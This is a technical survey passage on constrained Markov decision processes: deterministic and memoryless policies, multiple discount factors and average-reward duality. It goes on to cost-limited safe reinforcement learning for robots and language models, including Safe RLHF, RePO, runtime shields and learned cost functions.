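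Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, reduce the search to a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the version that Savas and colleagues use, a variable Δ(s,a) is 1 if the agent may take action a in state s and 0 otherwise, with

Σₐ Δ(s,a) ≤ 1 and x(s,a) ≤ M · Δ(s,a).

M is a constant at least as large as any occupancy entry, and 1/(1 − γ) is large enough for discounted visits. In the working/hazard example, allowing "fast" forces the occupancy of "careful" to 0 and that of "fast" to 8.47, which breaks the limit of 5. The solver must therefore allow "careful", which gives a reward of 10. Solvers usually start by letting Δ take fractional values. Here that allows the random policy again and gives an upper bound of 14.1 on the reward. The solver then has to try whole-number values, and in the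 worst case the number of combinations it tries grows exponentially with the number of states.

A near-optimal deterministic policy can be much easier to find than an optimal one. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* gives an algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The algorithm handles limits on expected cost and limits that must hold in every run.

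### States that look the same

A robot that has no memory and can't tell states s and s′ apart must choose each action with the same probability in both. Writing x(s) for the total occupancy of s, this means that x(s,a)/x(s) = x(s′,a)/x(s′), or

x(s,a) · x(s′) = x(s′,a) · x(s).

Each side of the equation is a product of two unknowns, as in demographic parity between groups whose sizes depend on the policy. It is linear only if the robot's actions don't affect how often it visits the two states.

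Suppose the robot starts in the first of two identical-looking rooms and can stay or switch rooms at each step, with γ = 0.9. If it always stays, it makes 10 discounted stays in room 1. If it always switches, it makes 5.26 discounted switches from room 1 and 4.74 from room 2. Averaging the two occupancy measures gives 5 stays and 2.63 switches in room 1, and 2.37 switches in room 2. Dividing each count by its room's total gives a policy that switches with probability 0.34 in room 1 and probability 1 in room 2. The robot can't follow this policy because its observations are the same in both rooms.

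Now suppose that room 2 has a charger, and the robot earns 1 whenever it stays there. A robot that can see the room number switches once and then stays, which earns 9. A robot that switches with the same probability p in both rooms earns

9p(1 − p)/(0.1 + 1.8p).

This is 0 for both deterministic policies and peaks at 3.13, when p = (√19 − 1)/18, or about 0.187. Because that number is irrational, no linear program with rational coefficients can single out this policy, as in the PCTL example. Letting the policy depend on time helps far more here than randomizing. The robot can switch at the first step and stay from then on, which earns the full 9 without any observations. Memory does not enlarge the set of discounted occupancy measures when the agent sees the whole state, but it can enlarge it greatly under partial observation.

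In *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, Müller and Montúfar (2021) describe the occupancy measures that agents without memory can achieve in a partially observable MDP (POMDP). They assume that every policy visits every state. If each state always produces the same sensor reading, then with S states, R possible readings and A actions, these occupancy measures must satisfy (S − R)(A − 1) quadratic equations. The equations depend only on the sensor, not on the transition probabilities, the discount factor or the starting state. Noisy sensors can produce polynomials of higher degree.

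The resulting set is a curved copy of the polytope of policies the agent can follow. It has the same number of corners, edges and higher-dimensional faces, joined in the same way. For the robot without room numbers, the polytope is the interval 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, and the set is a curve with two ends. Because the set is curved, a linear reward can be highest partway along an edge, as it is for this robot.

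The problem can also have several local maxima, so a solver may stop at a policy that is only locally optimal. For an agent with two actions and no observations, Müller and Montúfar prove that there are typically at most S + 2 points where a solver could stop. They also give examples in which both ends of the curve are local maxima. In a fully observed MDP, under mild conditions, every point where a solver could stop is globally optimal.

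Solving the polynomial problem directly can still work well in practice. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, tested this approach on random mazes with up to 199 states, where the agent could see only the eight neighbouring cells. With γ = 0.9999, their method achieved about as much reward as two alternatives and took less time. One alternative, which uses value functions instead of occupancy measures, failed to converge in about 15% of problems with discount factors that high.

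Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no general method can be efficient unless P equals NP. Giving the agent unlimited memory doesn't make planning easier, because the problem is then PSPACE-complete for a fixed horizon and undecidable for an infinite one.

### Two discount factors

Suppose that an operator discounts reward with γ = 0.5, because early output matters most, but discounts hazards with γ = 0.9. Let x and y be the occupancy measures of one stationary policy under the two factors. Division must give the same action probabilities for both, so

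x(s,a) · y(s) = y(s,a) · x(s).

The reward is linear in x, the hazard limit is linear in y, and each measure has its own linear flow constraints, but the equation that connects them is quadratic. Without that equation, a planner could choose x from "always fast" and y from "always careful", and so report a high reward and no hazards, although no policy achieves both.

In the working/hazard example, a stationary policy can choose "fast" with probability at most 0.549, while a policy that can depend on time can take its risks early, when reward counts most.

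| Policy | Reward with γ = 0.5 | Hazard visits with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 2 | 0 |
| Fast with probability 0.549 | 2.94 | 0.9 |
| Fast for eight steps, fast with probability 0.31 at the ninth, then careful | 3.63 | 0.9 |
| Always fast | 3.64 | 1.53 |

The third policy uses no more of the hazard limit than the second and earns almost as much as an agent with no limit. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary from a certain step onward. The third policy has this form. Before that step, the optimal policy may depend on the time and randomise, but randomising adds, in total, no more extra actions than there are constraints. An earlier paper, *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994), shows that stationary policies may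 not come close to the optimum when there are several discount factors.

Adding the step number to the state makes the problem linear again. If zₜ(s,a) is the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t, then x is the sum of 0.5ᵗzₜ and y is the sum of 0.9ᵗzₜ, so both are linear in z. The planner has to cut the sums off at a finite step, but with γ = 0.9 all steps after the first 100 have a total weight of only 0.0003. *Constrained dynamic programming with two discount factors* (1999) gives a practical algorithm for one objective and one constraint.

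Feinberg's reduction shows that finding the best stationary policy under several discount factors is NP-hard, even when the policy may randomise. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that when limits apply to parts of a larger process, finding a near-optimal stationary policy is also NP-hard, even if the policy may violate the limits slightly.

### A discounted reward with an undiscounted rule

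Many tasks combine a discounted cost with a rule that has no discounting, such as "reach the target with probability 1". Savas and colleagues show that such a problem may have no optimal policy at all. In their example, an agent can wait at no cost or go to the target at a cost of 1. If it goes with probability δ at each step, it is certain to arrive eventually, and its discounted cost is

δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

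With γ = 0.9, this is 0.53 for δ = 0.1 and 0.09 for δ = 0.01, and it approaches 0 as δ does. But at δ = 0 the agent never arrives, so for any policy the planner picks, another delays longer and has a lower discounted cost. The discounted cost and the arrival rule cause this problem only in combination.

Requiring a deterministic stationary policy removes this loophole, because the agent then either goes at once or never goes. There are finitely many such policies, so a best one exists, but Savas and colleagues prove that finding it is hard. In their construction, the agent is penalized only when it enters the target, so the best policy arrives as late as possible. The network has no randomness, so a deterministic stationary policy that revisits a state loops forever. The latest possible arrival therefore follows a path that visits every state exactly once, if one exists, and deciding whether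 one exists is NP-complete.

In *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020) handle general temporal rules that must hold with probability 1. They form the product of the MDP with an automaton that accepts runs that make certain transitions, called accepting transitions, infinitely often. They then make a copy of this product in which each accepting transition has a small chance of leading to a new absorbing state. A stationary policy satisfies the rule with probability 1 exactly when, in the copy, it reaches that state with probability 1.

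The planner then needs two occupancy measures, one of undiscounted visits in the copy to enforce the rule and one of discounted visits in the product to measure reward. Kalagarla and colleagues avoid the quadratic equation by giving both measures the same binary variables Δ(s,a). If Δ(s,a) = 0, both entries for (s,a) must be 0. Since at most one action per state has Δ = 1, both measures must come from the same deterministic policy.

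One test of the method used a robot that had to check on a baby repeatedly, return to its charger, avoid a danger zone and notify an adult if it disturbed the baby. On a 5 by 4 grid, the automaton had 57 states, the product had 1,140 states, and the program had 4,560 binary variables and took less than ten minutes to solve. On a 10 by 10 grid, the program had 22,800 binary variables. Raising only the reward at the baby's location from 10 to 50 increased the solving time on this grid from 46 seconds to 85 minutes.

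The same method can also limit other discounted totals, each with its own discount factor and occupancy measure. With such limits, requiring a deterministic policy may greatly reduce the reward, as it did in the working/hazard example. The constant M must also be chosen carefully, because undiscounted visits have no simple bound like 1/(1 − γ). If M is too small, the program may exclude good policies. Savas and colleagues note that computing the smallest safe value is NP-hard in general.

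### Several possible environments

A designer who is unsure of the transition probabilities may want one policy that is safe under each of several models. Each model has its own flow constraints and occupancy measure, and the same quadratic equation connects the measures. This is a form of partial observation in which the hidden part of the state is which model is true.

Suppose "fast" leads to a hazard with probability 0.2 on a dry floor and 0.4 on a wet one, and the agent doesn't know which floor it is on. "Always fast" makes 8.47 discounted fast choices on the dry floor and 7.35 on the wet one, while "always careful" makes none on either. Averaging the two policies' counts gives 4.24 and 3.68. A stationary policy must choose "fast" with probability 0.459 to match the first average and 0.424 to match the second, so no stationary policy matches both. An agent can match both by tossing a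 fair coin at the start to pick one of the two policies and remembering the result.

This case is easy to solve because the wet floor is always the more dangerous one. Capping expected hazard visits on the wet floor at 0.9 limits the probability of "fast" to 0.275, and the agent then earns 12.15 on the dry floor instead of 14.1. In general, an action that is cautious under one model may be risky under another, so planning for a single "worst" model is not enough.

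If the task has a deadline, the planner can restore linearity by recording everything the agent has observed and done. The probability of each complete record is the product of a factor from the agent's choices, which is the same under every model, and a known factor from the model. If the planner uses the first factor as its decision variable, every model's occupancy measure is linear in it. The same method works when sensors can't tell states apart. However, the number of records grows exponentially with the length of the task.

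For a short list of models, checking whether a given stationary policy is safe takes one system of linear equations per model. For an infinite set of models, even this check can be hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that the check is NP-hard for general sets, again using Hamiltonian cycles, but here the policy is fixed and the route is determined by the uncertain transitions. The set links transitions from different states by requiring the transition probabilities into each node to sum to 1. The lowest possible discounted number of visits to the start is then 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when the network has a Hamiltonian cycle.

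### Long-run averages

For long-run averages, linearity can fail even if the agent sees the whole state, may randomise and faces a single known model. Linearity always holds if every stationary policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that, under this condition, stationary policies produce every point of the polytope, and neighbouring corners differ in the action taken in exactly one state.

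The two-room robot doesn't meet this condition, even if it can see the room numbers, because under a policy of always staying it could settle in either room. Suppose the robot starts in room 1, gets a reward of 1 per step there, loses 1 for each switch and must spend at least 40% of its time in room 2. The flow constraints require only that it switch out of the two rooms equally often. The linear program's optimal solution is therefore to stay in room 1 for 60% of the time and in room 2 for 40%, without ever switching, for an average reward of 0.6. Division turns this into the policy "always stay", which keeps the robot in room 1 all the time.

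Stationary policies can get arbitrarily close to 0.6, but none reaches it. Switching with probability 0.02 in room 1 and 0.03 in room 2 gives the right shares and an average reward of 0.576, and rarer switching gives more. The set of occupancy measures of stationary policies is not convex, because it includes the points for staying in either room permanently but none of the points between them. A planner can avoid the faulty division by requiring a small minimum rate of switching, which is a linear constraint.

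*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves that penalties still give the right value in such cases. This property, called strong duality, means that the best reward under a limit equals the lowest value, over all penalty rates λ ≥ 0, of the best penalised reward. Strong duality usually follows from linear programming, which doesn't apply directly to a non-convex set. An MDP is weakly communicating if it has a set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and every policy eventually leaves all remaining states for good. The two-room robot meets this definition.

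The proof uses the fact that stationary policies produce every interior point and every corner of the polytope, and miss only some other boundary points. With the interior points, they can get as close as we like to the linear program's optimum. With the corners, they can reach the optimum for any fixed penalty, because some corner is always optimal. Both sides of the duality equation therefore have the same values as in the linear program, where duality holds. For the robot, the best λ is 1 per step of shortfall in room 2. Both rooms are then equally good, and the penalised reward is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

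Yu and colleagues use the theorem to analyse a learning algorithm for MDPs whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. Over T steps, the algorithm's total loss of reward and total constraint violation each grow roughly as T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for the best earlier method. Ignoring constants, these rates give 10,000 and about 32,000 respectively over a million steps.

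The theorem covers only one limit and assumes that some stationary policy satisfies that limit. With more limits, the linear program can have a solution when no stationary policy does. If the robot must never switch and must also spend at least 40% of its time in each room, the program's solution splits the time equally, but every stationary policy that stops switching eventually stays in one room forever. Yu and colleagues also leave open whether duality holds for stationary policies in MDPs that aren't weakly communicating, such as those where an early choice commits the agent to one of several regions it can never leave.

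## What happens to trained agents when a hard requirement becomes an average cost limit?

An operator may want a robot never to hit anyone, or a chatbot never to give a dangerous answer. Researchers often replace such a requirement with a limit on expected cost, because standard learning algorithms can handle that kind of limit. Many of the resulting agents meet the limit but still behave unsafely in individual runs. Others are unsafe because the cost function was wrong or because they still exceed the limit after training, and a stricter requirement would not have fixed either problem.

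### The customary limit for simulated robots

Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2019 and other researchers have since extended. In a typical task, a robot drives to a goal and incurs a cost of 1 when it touches a hazard. Researchers usually allow an expected cost of 25 per episode.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept positive limits for costs such as wear but argue for a limit of zero when any cost means a catastrophe. Even one collision with a person is unacceptable, so a limit of 25 is a training setting that researchers have to adjust from task to task, not a description of what the operator wants.

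They tested their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, and ten standard ones on seven tasks, giving the standard algorithms a cost limit of 0. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, and each result averages five training runs. They measured the share of episodes with no cost and the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with any cost counts as 0. Safe reward can be negative because robots lose reward for moving away from the goal.

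Wagner and colleagues also retrained four of the standard algorithms with a limit of 15. The table includes one of these, constrained policy optimization (CPO). Each cell gives the share of cost-free episodes, then the safe reward.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO, limit 0 | CPO, limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle inside a boundary | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 54%, 8.3 |
| Push a box to a goal | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 61%, 0.24 |
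| Drive to a goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 69%, 0.29 |
| Swim below a speed limit | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 0.1%, 0.00 |

With an average cost limit of 15, the swimming robot broke the speed limit in nearly every episode. Wagner and colleagues conclude that on the easier tasks the looser limit made agents less safe without improving their reward much. The swimming result is weak evidence about reward, because safe reward has to be close to 0 when almost every episode incurs a cost. CPO's result on the circling task contradicts the claim about reward, since its safe reward rose more than eightfold even though nearly half of the episodes counted as 0.

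Under a zero limit, CPO was mostly safe but achieved little. When the policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO ignores reward and makes whatever change reduces cost fastest. Suppose a robot can enter a workshop where one action earns a reward and another may cause an accident. An untrained robot sometimes chooses the dangerous action, so the fastest way to reduce cost is to enter the workshop less often. The robot then never learns to enter and choose the safe action.

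SB-TRPO avoids this by requiring each update to achieve only 75% of the largest cost reduction available in one step, which leaves room to improve the reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with exact updates in a finite MDP, cost falls to the lowest possible level and reward rises to the best achievable at that cost.

In practice, training uses noisy estimates, and SB-TRPO still had a violation in 21% to 34% of episodes on the four harder navigation tasks. The agents also draw each action from a bell-shaped distribution, which gives every action some probability. A zero limit requires forbidden actions to have zero probability, so these agents may only be able to approach it.

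On the "drive to a goal" task, SB-TRPO's average cost was 18, so the agent would meet the customary limit of 25. However, 32% of its episodes had a violation, and those episodes had an average cost of about 18/0.32 = 56.

### Turning a budget into limits on single actions

Because training alone did not eliminate violations, Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed. One kind of safeguard is a shield, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and substitutes another if necessary. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, derives the shield's rule from a cumulative budget. With a budget of B for T steps and a cost of Cₜ so far, the next action may cost at most

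g · (B − Cₜ)/(T − t),

where g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the first action may cost up to 0.1. If the agent has spent 8 after 50 steps, the next may cost only 0.04.

No action can cost more than what remains of the budget, so the total cost stays within the budget in every run, not just on average. This requires that an action within the remaining budget is always available, which may not be the case when a car is already sliding towards another.

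The formula suits costs that vary smoothly. If a collision had a cost of 1 and everything else had a cost of 0, a budget of 10 would forbid every collision until nine steps remained. The limit would then exceed 1 and, in light traffic, the shield would permit a collision at each remaining step. Tomashevskiy's cost depends on the distance to the nearest vehicle, so the guarantee applies to closeness, and its effect on collisions has to be measured.

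In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the shield reduced the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The reduction was largest on a racetrack, at 96%, and smallest at intersections, at 84%. The minimum distance to other vehicles or boundaries fell in all four tasks, so the shield did not simply keep cars further apart. The baseline was the same agent without a shield, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from tracking the budget. A shield with a fixed threshold might have prevented many of the same collisions.

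### Safe RLHF and the average over requests

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. The state is the user's request plus the response so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. Since the state contains the whole text, a rule about a single response needs no added memory. For example, "at most 1% of responses are harmful" is a linear constraint on the occupancy measure, although there are far too many possible texts for a linear program.

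Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, were the first to combine RLHF with a constrained MDP. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score cost, using separate human judgements for each. The cost model learned to give harmful responses positive costs and harmless ones negative costs. The requirement they began with was

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every request x and every response y the model might give.

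They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with a limit on the average,

E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. They trained the model with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the penalty during training.

After three rounds of training, the share of responses to test requests that human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful than the original, Alpaca-7B. From the second round onwards, researchers searched for requests that still produced harmful responses and added them to the training set, so the average limit was not the only cause of the improvement.

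Under this limit, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones, a weakness that *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero although the second response is harmful. In the danger-zone problems, a zero limit ruled out every violation because no cost could be negative. Here, a polite reply to a harmless question can have a negative cost, which offsets the positive cost of a dangerous reply.

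Peng and colleagues remove the credit by replacing each negative cost with 0. The requirement becomes

E[max(C(x, y), 0)] ≤ 0,

which holds only if the model never gives a response with a positive cost. This is still a linear constraint on the occupancy measure, with different weights. The per-response rule was therefore never outside the linear form. What makes it difficult is reaching a limit of exactly zero by training.

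Their algorithm, rectified policy optimization (RePO), divides each batch of responses into safe and unsafe. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and penalises cost in the unsafe ones. The penalty can rise to a maximum but never falls. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The cost model evaluated responses to one set of test requests, and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, evaluated responses to a second, partly overlapping set.

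| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, original | 6.24 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF was well within the average cost limit, but 23% of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. In a separate test, Peng and colleagues started with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer, but training it with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

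For both models, the average helpfulness score rose slightly with RePO, which has the stricter rule, and fell with Safe RLHF. A likely reason is that Safe RLHF's penalty on average cost also pushes the model to make safe responses even safer, for example by refusing more, while RePO does not.

### Limiting the worst responses

Per-response rules treat all harmful responses alike, so some researchers constrain the distribution of costs instead. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the trained model with a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. They aim for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that for every cost level t, the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to produce a response that costs more than t. The requirement at each t limits the probability of an event, so full dominance is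 a set of linear constraints. Dominance guarantees that the average cost, the CVaR and many other risk measures are no higher than the reference model's.

The constraint used in training is weaker. It sorts both models' costs from lowest to highest, compares them position by position, and requires the total improvement to reach some minimum, ignoring every position where the trained model is worse. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 5, and the trained model has a cost of 0 in 90% of responses and 100 in the rest. The total improvement is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so a minimum of 4 accepts the trained model, although its average cost has doubled to 10. The constraint would reject this model if all the weight were on the highest-cost tenth of responses. In the experiments, the trained models were still less harmful than those trained with Safe RLHF, including on a test set unlike the training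 data, and about as helpful.

In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) control how a language model generates text without changing its weights. They add the remaining safety budget to the state, update it as in Sauté RL, and make the task cost very large once the budget runs out. Safety costs cannot be negative, so a harmless sentence cannot offset a harmful one. A small additional network estimates which partial responses are likely to end well, and the system generates several candidates and keeps the best.

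Ji and colleagues prove that Sauté RL's guarantee of safety with probability 1 carries over to generated text. In practice, 91.04% of responses were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF. A rate below 100% does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem does not cover errors in the additional network or cases where every candidate is unsafe.

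The average limit is still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the weights unchanged, but it applies the trade-off between reward and cost from the Safe RLHF problem during generation. All these experiments used fairly small models, so they are better evidence about how the constraints compare than about how often current commercial systems cause harm.

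### When the cost function is wrong

Every limit described so far depends on the cost function, and people often find it easier to judge behaviour than to write down its cost. Dai and colleagues tested a cost model trained on data from all three rounds. It agreed with human labellers on whether a response was safe 85.83% of the time, and on which of two responses was more harmful 70.44% of the time. Even a model that never exceeds a cost of zero can therefore give responses people consider harmful.

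Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, show that learning costs from comparisons can produce a systematic error. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of judging trajectory 1 safer than trajectory 2 is

1/(1 + e^−(C₂ − C₁)),

where C₁ and C₂ are their costs. If the costs differ by 5, people prefer the safer trajectory 99.3% of the time, and if they differ by 50, practically always. The comparisons therefore reveal which trajectory is worse but very little about how much worse. In robot tasks, one collision often leads to several more, so a few trajectories have very high costs. The learned model underestimates these costs, and with them the average.

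The researchers measured the effect by training robots with the same limit but different cost functions. One set used the true costs, and another used costs from ordinary comparisons. A third used the method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), in which people label short segments of a trajectory as safe or unsafe. The table shows the true average cost after training.

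| Task | Limit | True costs | Comparisons | Labelled segments | Corrected comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 26.97 | 8.20 | 18.50 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 41.85 | 20.05 | 34.86 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 50.78 | 4.26 | 37.51 |

Robots that learned from comparisons exceeded their limits by 20% to 35%, while those that learned from labelled segments were too cautious. A segment counts as unsafe if any part of it is, so a safe state that usually comes just before an accident appears mostly in unsafe segments, and the method classifies it as unsafe too. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with feedback on every state and an exact fit, the learned cost is never below the true cost, so a policy that meets the learned limit also meets the true one. This caution can reduce reward. In the "Button" task, the robots that learned from segments averaged a reward of −2.01, compared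 with 8.96 for those that used the true costs.

The last column shows Li and colleagues' proposed correction. The cost model has to place unsafe trajectories above the threshold by a margin, which raises the costs of the worst ones. During training, the algorithm adjusts the margin until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the share that people label as unsafe. In their tests, a small starting margin left the costs too low, and a large one made the robots too cautious.

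### Telling the causes apart

An agent may be unsafe because it had the wrong requirement, the wrong cost function or incomplete training. The table uses cases from the experiments above to show how measurements can distinguish these causes.

| Cause | What the measurements show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An average limit was the wrong requirement | The average is within the limit, but many single runs or responses are unsafe | Safe RLHF on Llama: average −6.92, with 23% of responses unsafe |
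| The cost function was wrong | The learned average is within the limit, but the true average is above it | Comparisons on "Goal": true average 26.97, limit 20 |
| Training missed the limit | The average is above the limit even under the cost function used in training | A primal-dual method on "drive to a goal": average 17, limit 0 |

Several causes can be present at once. In the RePO experiments, the cost model rated 91% of the Llama model's responses safe, while GPT-4 rated only 69% safe on a different set of requests. The 9% that the cost model rated unsafe are a training failure, because the requirement allowed no positive costs. The 22-point gap may come partly from errors in the cost model, but it also reflects the change of judge and requests. Separating these effects would require applying both judges to the same responses and checking a sample by hand.

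*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. This addresses training error but not the other causes, because the guarantee still concerns average cost as the cost model measures it.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Li and colleagues, also defines a "safe" policy as one whose expected cost is below a threshold. Its algorithm guarantees with high probability that every policy the agent tries during training meets its limits. It starts from a known policy that meets them by a margin, such as a very cautious driving program, and assumes the worst plausible costs wherever data is scarce. If the designer has no such policy, the agent first has to find one, and the total violation during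 training is then bounded by a constant.

### When an average limit is enough

The case for average limits is that algorithms can meet them and that some harms do add up. In the experiments with true costs, the robots ended within 5% of their limits on all six Safety Gymnasium tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework Under a Linear Programming Formulation* reports that its method, which works directly with occupancy measures, earns near-optimal rewards, consistently stays within the limits and is less sensitive to training settings than standard methods. When Wagner and colleagues aimed for zero cost instead, none of the 11 algorithms came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks.

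An average limit is also easier to work with than a fixed penalty. Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF, which adjusts its penalty weight, with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high fixed weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the best weights in between did worse than Safe RLHF.

A cost limit of zero can sacrifice too much reward when the harm is minor. In the SB-TRPO experiments, raising one standard algorithm's limit from 0 to 15 on the "drive to a goal" task increased its safe reward from −2.2 to 1.2, but reduced the share of cost-free episodes from 88% to 66%. If touching a hazard only scratches the robot's paint, most operators would prefer the agent with the limit of 15.

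Whether an average limit is adequate depends on how much the total cost varies over many runs. Suppose a company makes 10,000 independent deliveries, each causing wear that costs 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The total has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of only 200, so limiting the average comes close to limiting what the company will pay. If instead each delivery has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that costs 10,000, and otherwise costs nothing, the average is still 1, but the company has a 37% chance of paying nothing and a 26% chance of paying at least 20,000.
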